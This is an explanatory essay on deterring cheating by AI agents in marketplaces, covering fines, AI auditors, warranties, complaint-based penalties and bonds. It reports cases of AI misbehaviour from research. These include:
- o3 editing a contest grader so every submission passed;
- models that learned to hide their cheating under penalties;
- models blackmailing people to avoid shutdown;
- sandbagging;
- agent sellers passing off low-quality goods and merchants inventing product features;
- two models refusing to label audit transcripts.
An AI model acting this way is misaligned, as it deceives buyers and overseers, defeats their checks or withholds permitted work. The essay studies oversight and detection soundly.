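Hochberg models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat and hide it, or report that a task is impossible. The right amount of credit depends on how well the auditor detects hidden cheating.

Suppose the importer's job pays $500 and honest work costs the agent $100. Cheating costs $25, and hiding it costs another $25. An agent caught cheating loses its payment but pays no fine. If the auditor catches 90% of open cheating, open cheating earns the agent only $25 on average, so whether it cheats depends on what hidden cheating earns.

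| | Auditor catches 20% of hidden cheating | Auditor catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from hidden cheating | $350 | $50 |
| The agent cheats if it thinks the chance that the job is impossible is above | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Credit needed for a report on an impossible job | More than $350 | More than $50 |

With the weaker auditor, the agent cheats even on jobs it could probably do. If it thinks a job has a 20% chance of being impossible, it expects $320 from honest work and $350 from hidden cheating.

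A credit of $360 would stop the cheating, but the agent would then report the job as impossible without trying it. The operator could check some of these reports and pay nothing for false ones. But if the operator checked more than about 3.5% of them, hidden cheating would again be the agent's best choice. With the better auditor, a credit of $60 would be enough to stop the cheating, and the agent would still rather try the job.

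The operator could also add a fine. If the auditor caught 20% of cheating, the fine would have to exceed $1,750, or about $2,330 if the auditor also wrongly flagged 5% of honest work. In Hochberg's example, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. To set it correctly, the operator must know how much cheating the auditor misses, which the operator can't learn from the auditor's own flags. Hochberg recommends comparing the auditor with an independent monitor that isn't used in training. The operator can avoid this problem by fixing the flaw that the cheating exploits, because even undetected cheating then earns nothing.

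There is some experimental evidence that penalties can teach models to hide their cheating. Hochberg cites a study that penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the penalised model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI gives this risk as its reason for not lowering the rewards of training runs that its misalignment monitors flag. But Hochberg notes that if OpenAI's expanded graders lower the reward for misconduct they detect, they impose the kind of penalty that is risky under his model.

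### Penalties that agents ignore

All these calculations assume that an agent weighs the penalty against the gain. Gans and Holden warn that a penalty in name only may not change how a trained agent ranks its options. For example, a fine on the owner's account affects the agent's behaviour only if the owner retrains it, changes its instructions or replaces it, or if the agent already considers such fines. The agent may also give up nothing by hiding, since it can use the developer's computers to do it. Gans and Holden's paper is theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that they don't test the proposed controls in a working company network.

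Tests of related measures have had mixed results. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* placed three leading models in a scenario where earlier models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. The instructions stated the probability of an audit, which varied from 0 to 95%. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found larger differences between models. Their agents set prices in a market with two sellers, where agents' prices tend to drift above the competitive level. When an overseer could veto prices, Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every kind of oversight they tried. An operator therefore has to measure each model's response to a penalty instead of calculating it from the size of the fine.

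### How well AI auditors detect misconduct

Human audits have to be rare, but a language model could read every transcript. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested this on transcripts from METR's tests of agents, which human reviewers had labelled for misconduct. They used GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as auditors. They also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original prompt.

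When set to wrongly flag 5% of honest transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking. In one clear case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Every auditor that reviewed this transcript flagged it.

The best auditors caught about 80% of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. In most of these examples, researchers had told models to sabotage their tasks and then removed the instructions from the models' written reasoning, so the figure may not apply to agents that sandbag on their own.

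False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose agents cheat on 30 of 1,000 jobs. An auditor that catches 98% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work will flag about 29 dishonest jobs and 49 honest ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports a similar ratio: 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

This can still save a lot of human work. At half an hour per job and $60 an hour, reviewing the 78 flagged jobs costs $2,340, while reviewing all 1,000 would cost $30,000. A larger market might not have enough reviewers even for the flagged jobs. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) concludes that when human review is scarce, an AI system's false-alarm rate matters as much as its ability to detect violations.

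If the marketplace fined agents automatically, without human review, honest agents would pay too. The fine would have to satisfy

gain < share audited × (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × fine.

Suppose a violation gains an agent $100. If the AI auditor read every job, the fine would need to be about $108, and about 49 honest agents would have to pay it. If it read only 5% of jobs, the fine would need to be about $2,150, and two or three honest agents would have to pay it. Wrongful fines average about $5.40 per honest job in both cases, so auditing less often only concentrates them on fewer agents. A person should therefore confirm each violation before the marketplace imposes a penalty.

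Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet suitable where it is essential to catch almost every case. The estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are correct:

share of cheating = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (7.8% − 5%) / (98% − 5%), or 3%. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the same flags would mean that agents had cheated on about 2% of jobs.

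### The last round, and warranties

A penalty that reduces future business does not deter a seller who expects none. Research on eBay found that sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and tests whether AI sellers behave similarly, using a simulated market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all based on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds.

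A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2, so a seller who passed it off as high quality made $6 instead of $4. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller. Researchers asked sellers about their plans before each round. Every seller intended to exploit the end of the market, and 63.4% planned to come back under a new identity after a bad record.

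Lei and colleagues then added a warranty. A seller could deposit $8 with a product that it advertised as high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality product could challenge the sale for $1 and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, the seller's expected profit from it is

6 − 8*p*,

which is less than the honest $4 when *p* is above one in four. The deposit works in the last round as well as in the first, because the seller loses it immediately.

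| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

Warranties worked less well under price pressure. When sellers received messages about a price war, they made an average of 8.0 false sales with warranties and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the messages were about higher platform fees or heavy debts, sellers with warranties made almost no false sales.

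The comparison is probably unfair to ratings. Buyers had enough money to buy every product, so no seller lost sales because of a bad rating. Each arrangement was also run only five times. The larger problem for the importer is that buyers in the simulation always learned the true quality after the sale. The importer may not notice an error in the credit notes for months and can't read the code to find it, so a warranty would help only if someone else audited the program.

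### A penalty based on complaints

A platform can see complaints even when nobody can verify sellers' claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty called CARP that uses only complaints. They tested it on AI merchants that wrote product listings and often invented features to win sales. Even when told to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure invented features at rates of 63% to 80%.

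Complaints are a noisy sign of dishonesty because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake and misled customers often don't complain. If *D* is the share of customers who complain and *r* is the merchant's reputation between 0 and 1, CARP lowers the reputation by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

The constant *c* sets the overall severity. Complaints below the allowance *τ* (about 7.5% in the tests) carry no penalty, so honest merchants don't lose reputation for ordinary mistakes. The factor with *λ* (about 3.6) makes each complaint above the allowance count more against highly rated merchants. Yang and colleagues assume that customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same dishonesty produces fewer complaints.

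Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a flat penalty on every complaint and 89% under CARP without the allowance. CARP also had the best overall result of the policies tested, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' losses.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by sending them to other merchants, and by itself it barely changed how often merchants invented features. They became more honest only when a second component, SPARC, added a short note to their instructions after their reputation fell. The note told them to reconsider whatever might have caused the fall, without mentioning honesty. A version of SPARC that kept the note in place cut the rate of invention by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Unrelated notes added at the same moments had almost no effect.

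This supports Gans and Holden's warning about penalties that exist only in name. The note also has to reach the merchant's model, and an owner who profits from false claims could remove it. A platform could perhaps include the note in the message it sends when a merchant's rating falls.

CARP stops working when complaints from misled customers are hardly more common than mistaken complaints. This is a serious problem for credence goods such as the importer's program, because a buyer who doesn't notice bad work won't complain.

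### New names and bonds

If an agent can open a new account, a marketplace can't make its reputation worse than a newcomer's. If an established record is worth $300 more in future profit than a fresh one, the largest reputation penalty is therefore $300. If the marketplace audits 5% of jobs, that penalty deters cheating only when the agent would gain less than $15 (5% of $300).

A *bond* is a deposit that an agent's owner pays before starting work and loses if an audit confirms cheating. The owner can then open an account under a new name, but must pay another bond. The table shows the bond needed when cheating gains $100, an audit costs $30 and always detects cheating, and an owner who is caught loses only the bond.

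| Share audited | Bond must exceed | Audit cost per job | Cost of locking up the bond for a month, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $1.50 | $8.33 |
| 20% | $500 | $6.00 | $2.08 |
| 50% | $200 | $15.00 | $0.83 |

Auditing 20% of jobs has the lowest total cost of these three options. It also excludes fewer small developers, who might do good work but lack the $2,000 deposit.

Gatta and colleagues study stakes that grow with the amount of money an agent handles. Suppose an agent handles $10,000, could steal 80% of it, and earns a 10% fee if it is honest. Starting again under a new name costs $500, or 5% of the money, and locking up a stake costs 2% of its value. Leaving aside future business and the cost of doing the work, theft doesn't pay if the stake is more than

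(0.80 − 0.10 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.02) = 66%

of the money, or about $6,630. If a new name costs nothing, the figure rises to about $7,140. The stake also makes honest work less profitable. Here it costs the agent about $133 of its $1,000 fee, and Gatta and colleagues find that such costs can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

The marketplace must also decide who receives a forfeited bond. If the money goes to the buyer, as in the warranty experiment, the buyer gains from false accusations and so should not decide whether the agent cheated.

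Bonds are much less practical against an agent that could never have done the job honestly. Such an agent gains the whole $500 by cheating, so if 5% of jobs are audited, the bond would have to exceed $9,500 to deter it. For a single contest, auditing the winner before paying is far cheaper, at $30.
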